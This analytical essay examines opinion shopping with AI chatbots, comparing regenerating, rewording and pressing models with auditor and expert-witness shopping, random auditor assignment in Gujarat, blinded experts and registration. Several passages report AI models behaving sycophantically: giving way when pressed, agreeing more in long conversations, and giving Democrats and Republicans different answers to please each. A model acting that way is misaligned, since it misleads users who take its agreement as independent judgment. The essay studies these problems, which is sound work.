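Whether this happens depends on how strongly users respond to political fit, which can't be determined from the choice experiment. The same gap between Democrats and Republicans could come from users who react strongly to slight differences between models or weakly to large ones. Across the response strengths that Törnberg and colleagues consider plausible, differences grow in some simulations but not in others, and their main simulation uses a value near the top of the range. The simulated users also ignore price and quality, and only politics attracts them to a model at the start.

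The choice experiment used existing commercial models, while the feedback experiment used copies the researchers had trained. Nobody has shown that people would notice the difference between those copies or choose between them because of it. Törnberg and colleagues suggest letting people choose blind. Real feedback is also less consistent than feedback from a synthetic Democrat who always prefers the most popular Democratic answer. Companies disclose little about how they use feedback, and some may already balance it across users.

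Sycophancy could keep competing models from diverging politically. If a model learns to give Democrats and Republicans different answers, it can keep both as users without moving toward either party. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that identified each user's party. Mistral then changed its answer on about 19–24% of questions depending on the party named, but Qwen did so on only 3–4%. These figures come from one run per model family. Users of such a model would get agreement without shopping for it, and rival models would not give them a different answer that might make them suspicious.

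Pooling feedback across companies would also be hard. A company acting alone can pool only its own users' feedback, which helps little if Democrats and Republicans use different companies' models. Rivals have commercial reasons not to share their data, and someone would have to decide whose preferences the shared target should reflect.

Separate AI models with different political views may be preferable, at least if they are open about their politics. The political economist Andrew Hall told Stanford's business school that such a choice would mean no company was dictating values to everyone. He also asked whether it is good for people to hear only what they already believe. Much depends on whether they know the model is partisan, since a user who thinks it is neutral will take its agreement as independent support.

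## Regenerating and rewording until an AI model agrees

A user can get several opinions from one AI model, because it may answer the same question differently the next time. If the answer is that a plan is too risky, the user can try for a different one in three ways. Regenerating means asking the same question again, in a new conversation or with the button many chatbots have for replacing an answer. Rewording means changing the question. Pressing means objecting to the answer until the model changes it.

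Someone who regenerates a response until the model approves is shopping for an opinion, as a company does when it tries one auditor after another. Rewording the prompt can work like writing a consultant's brief to favor a particular answer, and pressing the model to change its answer encourages it to give in. All three also have honest uses. For example, a user might reword a prompt to add a budget they forgot to mention, or push back because they spotted a mistake.

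### Why one model gives different verdicts

A language model builds its answer by predicting which words are likely to come next, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Ask the AI*. Several continuations may be plausible at each step, and chatbots usually choose among them partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the model takes the most likely continuation and mostly gives the same answer when asked the same question again. At higher settings, chance may decide whether an answer begins with "Yes" or "No", and the model will probably go on to give reasons for whichever it began with.

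The prediction also depends on everything the user has typed, including hints about the answer they want. Someone who complains about their boss for an hour and then asks whether to resign may get a different answer from someone who opens with the question. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model.

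### What repeated draws are worth

Suppose a model approves a plan in 10% of its answers to the same question. The chance of at least one approval is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) in ten answers and 88% in twenty. A client who pays $45,000 for each opinion may give up after one refusal, but a chatbot user can get another answer in a few seconds.

If a model gives the same verdict every time, regenerating won't change it, but rewording the prompt may. For example, a model that always rejects a plan funded by a loan might always approve the same plan when the user leaves out the loan.

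Several answers from one model are weaker evidence than as many opinions from separate advisers. Five people with different experience may notice different problems, whereas a model that has learned something false about restaurants is likely to repeat the mistake in all five answers. Regenerating shows whether the model tends to favor or oppose a plan, but not whether its assessment is correct.

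The human advisers in the earlier examples approved 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. Suppose a model is just as accurate on a single draw but has a fixed leaning on each plan. It approves a plan in 90% of draws if it leans in favour and in 10% if it leans against. It leans in favour of 87.5% of good plans and 25% of bad ones, which gives the same overall approval rates as the advisers:

good plans: (0.875 × 0.9) + (0.125 × 0.1) = 0.80

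bad plans: (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.30

The table shows the probability that a plan is good, if it was as likely to be good as bad at the start.

| What the audience knows | Separate advisers | Draws from one model |
|---|---|---|
| One opinion, an approval | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Five opinions, all approvals | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Five opinions, at least one approval, the rest hidden | 0.55 | 0.62 |
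| Five opinions, exactly one approval | 0.02 | 0.14 |

If this model tends to approve a plan, the probability that the plan is good is 0.78. Generating more answers can only confirm that tendency, so even a thousand approvals could not raise the probability above 0.78.

An approval from a hidden search of five draws is slightly stronger evidence when all five come from one model, because a model that leans against a plan will often refuse it five times in a row. But a user can easily make twenty draws, and the probability then falls to 0.52.

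A user who remembers every response can count them to avoid being misled. One approval in ten responses almost certainly means that the model usually rejects the plan, so the probability that the plan is good is 0.14.

### How much verdicts vary in practice

The most detailed measurements are of moral judgments. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models released by early 2025 assigned fault to the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or answered that there was too little information to judge.

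When asked the same question three times, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time for 96% of the posts. DeepSeek V3, the least consistent of the four models, did so for 87%. On average, two different models agreed on only 71% of posts. A user who disliked a verdict would therefore usually have had a better chance of getting a different one by switching models than by regenerating once or twice. The temperature was fairly low (0.4), and a higher setting would probably have produced more variation.

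The researchers then changed the posts or the instructions and compared each new verdict with the model's most common verdict on the original.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edit, such as adding a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Adding a hint about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Retelling the story in another voice | 24.3% |
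| Giving the story without asking for a verdict | 55% |

Rewording a post also means asking the model again, so some of these verdicts would have changed anyway. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the small edits no more disruptive than asking again, because on average the three original verdicts were not all the same for 8.3% of posts. But that figure includes every post where any of the three verdicts differed, whereas the table compares one new verdict with the most common original one. By the table's measure, asking again would probably change only about 3–6% of verdicts, so even the small edits may have had a slight effect.

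Retelling the story changed the verdicts much more than chance can explain. One version was a third-person account that called the narrator "the main person". Another kept the first person but dropped the forum's jargon and ended by asking "Am I at fault?" The researchers accept that such changes can subtly alter how responsible someone seems, so some of the new verdicts may have been reasonable.

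#### Which rewording helps the user

Arguing one's own case could make the verdict less favorable. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models gave the verdict that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four gave the verdict that he was at fault. Across all posts, similar statements raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

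Leaving out the request for a verdict was far more effective at avoiding blame. In a smaller sample, the models put all the blame on the narrator 38% of the time when asked to judge, but 9% of the time when given only the story. In response to the story alone, they tended to offer support and practical advice, and about a fifth of these replies contained no verdict.

Another model sorted these free-form replies into categories, which is hard to do reliably. Two people who sorted a sample chose the same category only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the reply blamed the narrator. Even allowing for some errors, the fall from 38% to 9% suggests that users can get a much kinder answer just by telling the story and waiting for a response, perhaps without realising that they have avoided the question.

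#### Close cases

Verdicts changed after a post was edited in 54% of tests where the model had originally found no one at fault, compared with 9% where it had blamed the other person. Verdicts were also more likely to change after an edit if they varied between identical requests. Regenerating and rewording therefore seem to work best on close cases, where one favourable answer is a poor guide to what the model usually says.

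Four reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when tested with different instructions. All the models in the study are well over a year old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

### Choosing the model and prompt that give the desired result

Researchers who use AI models to analyse texts can also shop for a result. A political scientist might ask a model to label thousands of sentences from party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, then test whether two parties differ. The labels depend on the model and the wording of the prompt, so someone who wants to find a difference could try several combinations and report the one that shows it.

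Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this would work. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from earlier social science research, using 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, and compared each result with the result from human labels.

In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no statistically significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. In 68.3% of cases where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed its direction. The temperature was zero, so these figures reflect switching models and rewording prompts, not regenerating answers.

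Insisting on a good model only partly protects a suspicious reviewer. Even with the seven best models, at least one combination of model and prompt found a false difference in 69.7% of cases. These models found a false difference about 27% of the time on average, and with at least five prompts each, there were at least 35 combinations. If their errors had been independent, at least one combination would have found a false difference in more than 99.99% of cases. The actual figure is much lower because good models tend to make mistakes on the same hypotheses. Someone looking for a false result therefore gains less from each extra attempt, but agreement among several models is also weaker evidence than it appears.

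These figures show what a determined researcher could do, not how often anyone does it. The human labels are also an imperfect standard. Errors were most common when the result from those labels was close to the usual significance threshold, where a few different labels can change the conclusion.

Even researchers who try only one combination of model and prompt will often get a wrong answer. Baumann and colleagues found that the best models led to incorrect conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses without any deliberate selection. A reader who sees one false result from one model and prompt cannot tell whether the researcher was unlucky or kept trying until it appeared.

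### What users are known to do

No published study appears to count how often people regenerate an answer until it agrees with them. The closest figures come from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used a model to classify users' messages in a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Users repeated a request without adding anything in 4.8% of messages, and tried again with a clarification, correction or other feedback in another 26.5%. The second kind made up 83% of messages sent after the fifth turn of a conversation.

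People evidently retry often, but these categories do not record why. Someone who repeats a request may want a second version of a poem, and someone who gives feedback may be pointing out an error. The counts could also miss many attempts to get agreement. A user who asks again in a new conversation appears to be making a first request, and the researchers counted a substantial rewording as a new request. Clicking a button to regenerate an answer may not produce a message.

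Interviews suggest that people may prefer rewording to regenerating. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people, mostly students, use Microsoft's Copilot to look up information and plan a trip. Many believed that rewording a question would change the answer, but that repeating it later would not, unless Copilot's sources had changed. When they did not get the information they wanted, they often blamed their own prompts.

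Someone with these beliefs has little reason to regenerate. They may take the first answer as the model's settled view. If the answer changes after they reword the question, they will probably think the new wording caused the change, even when it was due to chance.

The eight people interviewed for *From Prompting to Partnering* (Thu and Kocaballi, 2025) mostly talked about refining prompts to get more accurate or detailed answers. One who asked about programming, for example, had learned to specify the language. One ChatGPT user sometimes had to refine prompts several times "to get the answer I'm looking for", which sounds like opinion shopping but may also have been about accuracy or detail.

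Asking again can correct mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, then retry them with follow-up prompts. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for the launch of Tesla's first car, kept asking about the details, and reached the right answer.

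Repetition also made people more confident without changing their minds. Participants became more confident in 19 of 47 cases but changed their answer in only three. One reason they gave was that ChatGPT had said the same thing several times. If the model was repeating the same mistake, they had little reason to feel more certain.

#### Pressing a model to give way

A user who presses a model to agree reveals which answer they want, so pressing works better on more sycophantic models. In Naveed and Fain's tests with a simulated user, the ordinary version of a model ended with the right answer less often than the version told to put accuracy first.

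Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has looked for similar behaviour in real conversations. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and used an automatic classifier to find those in which people sought personal guidance. It then used a second classifier to detect sycophancy, partly by checking whether Claude maintained its position when challenged. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, rising to 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

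These rates count giving way under pressure together with other behaviour, such as excessive praise, so they do not show how often users pressed Claude or how often pressing worked. Anthropic was also judging its own product, though it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. It reports that a later model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, so pressing may now work less well on that subject.

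### Telling correction from the search for agreement

A company that stores discarded answers could check whether users stop when they get the verdict they want. Suppose a model approves one kind of business plan 30% of the time. If users who regenerate stop for reasons unrelated to the verdict, about 30% of the answers they stop at should be approvals. If 70% are approvals, users are probably selecting for them, though they might be doing so for another reason, such as the model explaining its approvals more fully than its rejections.

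An experiment could test whether people retry to correct mistakes or to get agreement. Participants would first say which answer they hoped for. The researchers would then randomly assign each person a first answer that was either welcome or unwelcome, with reasoning that was either sound or obviously flawed. People who only wanted to correct mistakes would retry when the reasoning was flawed, even if they welcomed the answer. People seeking agreement would retry after unwelcome answers even when the reasoning was sound, and would accept welcome answers even when it was flawed.

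Even then, someone might retry after an unwelcome answer because they believed it was wrong. The researchers would therefore need to ask participants what they expected as well as what they hoped for, and include people whose hopes and expectations differ. For example, a writer might hope that her novel is good but expect to hear that it is poor. A harsh verdict should not surprise her, so if she regenerates it anyway and stops at the first positive one, she is probably looking for agreement.

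## Rules that disclose or remove the choice of adviser

Rules against opinion shopping can require the client to reveal the earlier answer or let someone else choose the adviser. Others hide the client's identity from the adviser or commit the client to publishing whatever the adviser finds. Such rules can apply without anyone having to establish why the client asked again. Most of them close only one or two of the four channels, and researchers have tested few of the rules.

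### Revealing the earlier opinion

US public companies must report a change of auditor within four business days, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*. They must also disclose any disagreements with the departing auditor over the past two financial years and the months since, according to SEC staff guidance, and state whether they consulted the new auditor about certain accounting matters before hiring it. PLI, a legal education organisation, reproduces a 2008 filing in which a company said it had not consulted PricewaterhouseCoopers in this way. The rules for small companies in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008) also covered material transactions that a company accounted for differently from the way its former auditor apparently would have. Broadview's $4 million fee was a transaction of this kind.

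These rules leave much of the search hidden. A company need not name the firms it approached but did not hire, because the SEC dropped its proposal to require this. An auditor who gives way to a threat of dismissal keeps the client, so the company has no change of auditor to report. It also has none to report when its accounting firm replaces one of the firm's own partners, as Andersen did with Carl Bass.

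The SEC adopted its disclosure rules in 1988, and Lennox found signs of shopping in US audits from 1996 to 1998, so disclosure did not end the practice. It may have made shopping rarer, but Lennox could not test this without comparable US companies that were exempt from the rules.

English courts can learn more about a rejected adviser, because a party needs the court's permission to use an expert witness. In *Avantage Cheshire Ltd Ors v GB Building Solutions Ltd Ors* (2023), the claimants had permission to call a particular forensic scientist and had to ask again before replacing her. The court can attach a condition to its permission, such as disclosure of the first expert's report.

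In *Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon* (2011), the Court of Appeal made disclosing the earlier expert's report the usual condition for relying on a new expert. According to Richard McKeown, Wetherspoon's solicitor, a man who had tripped in the company's kitchen said that the fall had left him with chronic pain throughout his body. Before suing, he named three orthopaedic surgeons he might use, and Wetherspoon objected to none of them. One examined him in 2007 and wrote a report. The claimant never disclosed it, and later relied on a fourth surgeon. The court held that he could use the new report only if he disclosed the old one. Lord Justice Hughes reasoned that an expert's main duty is to the court, so the report "should say exactly the same whoever instructed him".

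The condition matters because an approval that follows a refusal is much weaker evidence than one obtained at the first attempt. But Wetherspoon learned about the first report partly by luck. According to Simon Allen in the Law Gazette, the fourth surgeon mentioned in his report that the claimant had already seen a Bristol surgeon for a medico-legal consultation. Allen thought Wetherspoon would probably have suspected nothing if the claimant's lawyer had used another surgeon from the original list.

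The rule also does not normally cover advice that a claimant buys privately before starting the formal steps towards a claim. Litigation Letter's *Disclosure of expert’s report* explains that such advice stays privileged, so the other side cannot demand to see it. A claimant with enough money could therefore consult several surgeons and nominate only the favourable ones. JIPLP's *Further pressure on expert privilege* (2011) raised a harder case, in which a party hires an expert to give evidence but then keeps the expert as a private adviser.

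Later courts applied the rule more widely. Maitland Chambers' *Adams & Ors v Allen & Overy & Ors* (2013) reports a ruling that it covers all fields of litigation. Charles Russell Speechlys' *Expert Shopping* describes a dispute over a fire. The first expert wrote no report but gave his view to the defendant's solicitors, who noted it. The court let the defendant use a new expert only if the defendant disclosed the note. According to the Expert Witness Institute's *Alleged delays in treating suspected cauda equina syndrome*, courts want a strong case before ordering disclosure of solicitors' notes.

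The disclosure rule may simply move the selection of experts to an earlier stage. Allen advised claimants' lawyers to study an expert's CV and experience before nominating one, since they would effectively be limited to the first report. A lawyer who does this may find a more competent expert or a more lenient one, and choosing a lenient expert at the start leaves no rejected report to disclose.

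### Assigning auditors at random in Gujarat

The best evidence on taking the choice of adviser away from the client comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Under a scheme that began in 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measured air and water pollution on three visits and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, cost about $800 to carry out. But the average price of an audit was about $480, and factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–300. Many auditors were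 evidently not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of $900 in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
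- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received $700 an audit and the most accurate half received $1,050.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to some of the factories that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The auditors also placed a suspiciously high 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range.

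Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported a legal reading 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still placed 39% of factories just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, which helps to separate selection from accommodation. The same firm reported legal readings 18 percentage points less often at factories in the new system than in the old one, so better firms joining the new system cannot explain the change. Most of these firms could evidently measure pollution honestly, but did so less often when the factory chose and paid them. Comparing the same firms' readings with the engineers' gives less certain evidence (*p* = 0.12), because the researchers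 had far fewer repeat readings.

#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system, and most of the fall was in water pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the four researchers' own research network, describes a 28% fall in air and water pollutants, but the separate estimate for air was small enough to be due to chance.

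The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, many of which were still over the limit afterwards. This fits how the regulator used its powers, which gave the worst polluters the most to lose from an honest report. In over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity, compared with less than 10% of cases where the reading was under 1.5 times the limit.

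The size of the average fall also depends on a few factories in the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had other evidence that these readings were genuine.

#### Which parts of the package the trial can separate

The trial shows that the whole package worked, but not whether assigning auditors at random would have worked alone. Every factory in the new system got all three changes: an assigned auditor, central payment and repeat visits. The researchers considered the sample too small to test each part separately.

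Reported pollution in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when the bonuses began. This suggests that auditors became more honest when accuracy affected their pay. But they also received a new allocation of factories at the start of the second year and learned how the researchers had scored their first-year readings, so the bonuses may not explain the whole jump.

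Tentative evidence also supports the repeat visits. Auditors under the old system became more accurate after engineers visited one of their factories, presumably because they realised the engineers could visit again.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Assigned auditors may still skip the measurements if the fee is too low to cover them, or take a bribe if nobody checks their work. If factories can choose their auditors, checks give only a weak incentive to report honestly, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

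Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that leaves neither the auditor nor the regulator any discretion. According to 3ie, which supported the study, the revised rules cited its findings. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effects might weaken over time, for example if the engineers who checked the readings began to collude with the auditors.

### Rotation, joint experts and court appointment

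Mandatory rotation limits how long a client can keep the same auditor, but lets the client choose the next one. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change auditors after ten years, with some extensions. In the United States, three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of mandatory rotation, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not include it.

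An auditor who must leave soon has less future income to protect, so a threat of dismissal should be less effective. The successor may also find mistakes that the old auditor let through. But if learning the business costs the successor $300,000, it must recover $30,000 a year over a ten-year term, or $100,000 a year over three years. A new auditor may also miss more errors because it knows the company less well. When every company changes auditors on a schedule, investors can no longer treat a change as a sign of a dispute.

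Assigning auditors for several years at a time would avoid some of these costs. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor must spend heavily to learn a client's books.

English judges can order the parties to instruct a single joint expert. If the parties know the experts' usual views, each will object to those whose views most favour the other side, so the expert they accept will probably be moderate. In Bernstein's example about damages, this would favour an expert with a typical estimate over one from either end of the range. A joint expert also has no single client to please, but a mistake may go unchallenged, as with any single expert.

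US judges can appoint experts themselves, but Robertson and Yokum (2012) report in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* that judges almost never do, for cultural and economic reasons.

### Experts who do not know which side is paying

*Blind Expertise* (Robertson, 2010) proposed a way to keep experts neutral while leaving the parties in charge. A litigant asks an intermediary for an expert opinion. The intermediary chooses a qualified expert and pays for a review of the case without saying which side requested it. The expert can't favor that side without knowing which it is, though a carelessly assembled file might reveal it.

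Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial in which a medical expert testified for each side. They randomly varied whether one of the experts was blinded and whether the judge explained what blinding meant. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. Having a blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for that expert's side. Starting from 46%, that would mean about 63% finding negligence if the patient's expert was blinded and 30% if the doctor's was. Having a blinded expert also moved the damages by more than $100,000 in that side's favour.

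In the staged case, the doctor had been negligent, so a blinded expert for the defence made jurors less likely to reach the right verdict. The experiment therefore measured how much jurors trust blinded experts, but not whether those experts deserve it. Blinded experts should deserve trust more often than experts whom lawyers pick, if Murrie and Boccaccini's findings on allegiance hold in real trials.

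The effect may also depend on the kind of case. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* found that blinding made experts more credible when juries deliberated, although other facts and the jurors' values also mattered. In a criminal trial, a blinded expert made a not guilty verdict more likely when testifying for the defence but did not similarly help the prosecution.

Blinding does not stop a party from shopping for a favourable expert. The Expert Institute's *“Blinding” Expert Witnesses*, a page from a company that supplies experts to lawyers, explains that a party can keep an unfavourable blinded report private, but that its lawyers would have to disclose how many blinded experts they had consulted. In a dispute over whether a Picasso is genuine, a party could keep asking blinded experts until one called the painting counterfeit, but a jury that knew how many experts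 had been consulted could guess that the others had disagreed.

### Promising to publish before the result is known

An independent adviser is of little use to the public if the client can withhold the report. Registration makes withholding easier to notice, because evaluators publicly record their study, its measures and the planned analysis before they collect data. Medical researchers routinely do this for clinical trials. Wolf and colleagues argue for doing the same in education based on signs that developers withhold results, rather than on a test of registration.

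A register can help readers even if some results stay hidden. If a register had shown that the developer in the earlier example published only half of its studies, readers could have assumed that the unpublished ones had worse results and corrected the published average.

Registration also makes it harder to hide results within a study. Suppose a programme has no effect and an evaluator measures three unrelated outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, there is a 14% chance that at least one result will look statistically significant. If the evaluator reports only one outcome, a reader can see from the register that there were three and ask about the other two.

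A promise to publish everything would spare readers this guesswork. For example, the contract could give the evaluator the right to publish without the client's permission. The promise needs to take effect when the work starts, because a duty to publish only finished reports would not have covered PwC's undelivered report on Robodebt or Clayton Utz's draft advice. It would also have to cover pilots, or developers could relabel failed trials as pilots.

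Neither measure prevents framing. An owner can register an easy test and a weak comparison group, then publish the results in full, though readers can at least see and judge those choices.

### Procedures for AI advice

The same remedies could apply when someone uses an AI model's answer to persuade others. Suppose a director wants to show her board AI models' answers about a plan to open a second factory. Before asking, she sends the board's secretary the exact question, the names of three models and a promise to ask each one five times. She then gives the board all 15 answers and reports how many were favorable.

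Without the promise, she could show only the best answer, so the board learns much more from the count than from any single approval.

| Procedure | What it should prevent | What it leaves open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every answer and report the count | Suppression | Answers from a private account | Proposal; similar duties exist for auditors and expert witnesses |
| Fix the models and question beforehand | Selection after seeing the answers | A loaded question or a model chosen for its reputation | Proposal; similar to registering a study |
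| Let someone else choose the model | Selection of an agreeable model | Sycophancy in the assigned model | Proposal; random assignment worked for auditors as part of a package |
| Keep the user's preference out of the question | Accommodation | Facts the user leaves out | Researchers have tested how hints affect answers, but not whether decisions improve |

The answer can still be wrong when the question and model are fixed. Baumann and colleagues found that even the best models often led to wrong conclusions without deliberate selection. The director's question might also leave out the large loan that would pay for the factory. The secretary could reduce this risk by letting a director who opposes the plan add facts to the question.

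The director could also try several models at home and register the one whose answer supported her decision. This is like privately sounding out surgeons before a lawsuit, but it costs almost nothing and leaves no bill or appointment for anyone to discover. Testing models beforehand would be less useful if the secretary chose the final wording or drew the model by lot from an approved list.

Drawing lots would not help much if all the models on the list were sycophantic. In Gujarat, the auditors' work was also checked. The secretary could similarly check the models by asking each one about the company's past plans and counting how often it approved plans that failed. These plans should never have been made public, since a model may have learned the outcome of a well-known failure in training. Pooling feedback from a wider range of users would instead change how developers train the models.

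In a blinded version of the procedure, the question would be written by someone who does not know which option the director prefers. The benefit is uncertain, because in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, retelling a story in another voice changed far more verdicts than adding a hint about who was to blame. A rewrite meant to be neutral could therefore affect the answer more than the hint it removed. Hiding a preference may matter more in long conversations, where Calacci found sycophancy tends to be worse.

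### Whether limits on choice protect bad advisers

Clients often have good reasons to leave an adviser. An auditor, for example, may be careless or raise too many false alarms, and has less reason to improve if the client cannot leave. Freedom to choose can also reward good advisers. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's old market.

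But someone other than the client can punish bad work. In Gujarat, the engineers' checks lowered the pay of inaccurate auditors, and factories had no say in this. Disclosure rules restrict clients even less. Norton Rose Fulbright's *How will the Court deal with requests to change expert witnesses?* describes a case in which an English court agreed that the claimants appeared to be shopping for an expert. The court still let them change experts because it thought they should have one they had confidence in. In return, they had to disclose the old expert's draft reports and other records of his opinions.

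Taking the choice of adviser away from clients is safest when someone can check the advice. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading within days, and a regulator can compare an auditor's going-concern opinions with later bankruptcies across many companies. Nobody can check advice on a reorganisation in these ways, so an assigned consultant could give poor advice for years without losing work. For such advice, it is probably better to let clients choose but make them disclose the opinions they rejected.
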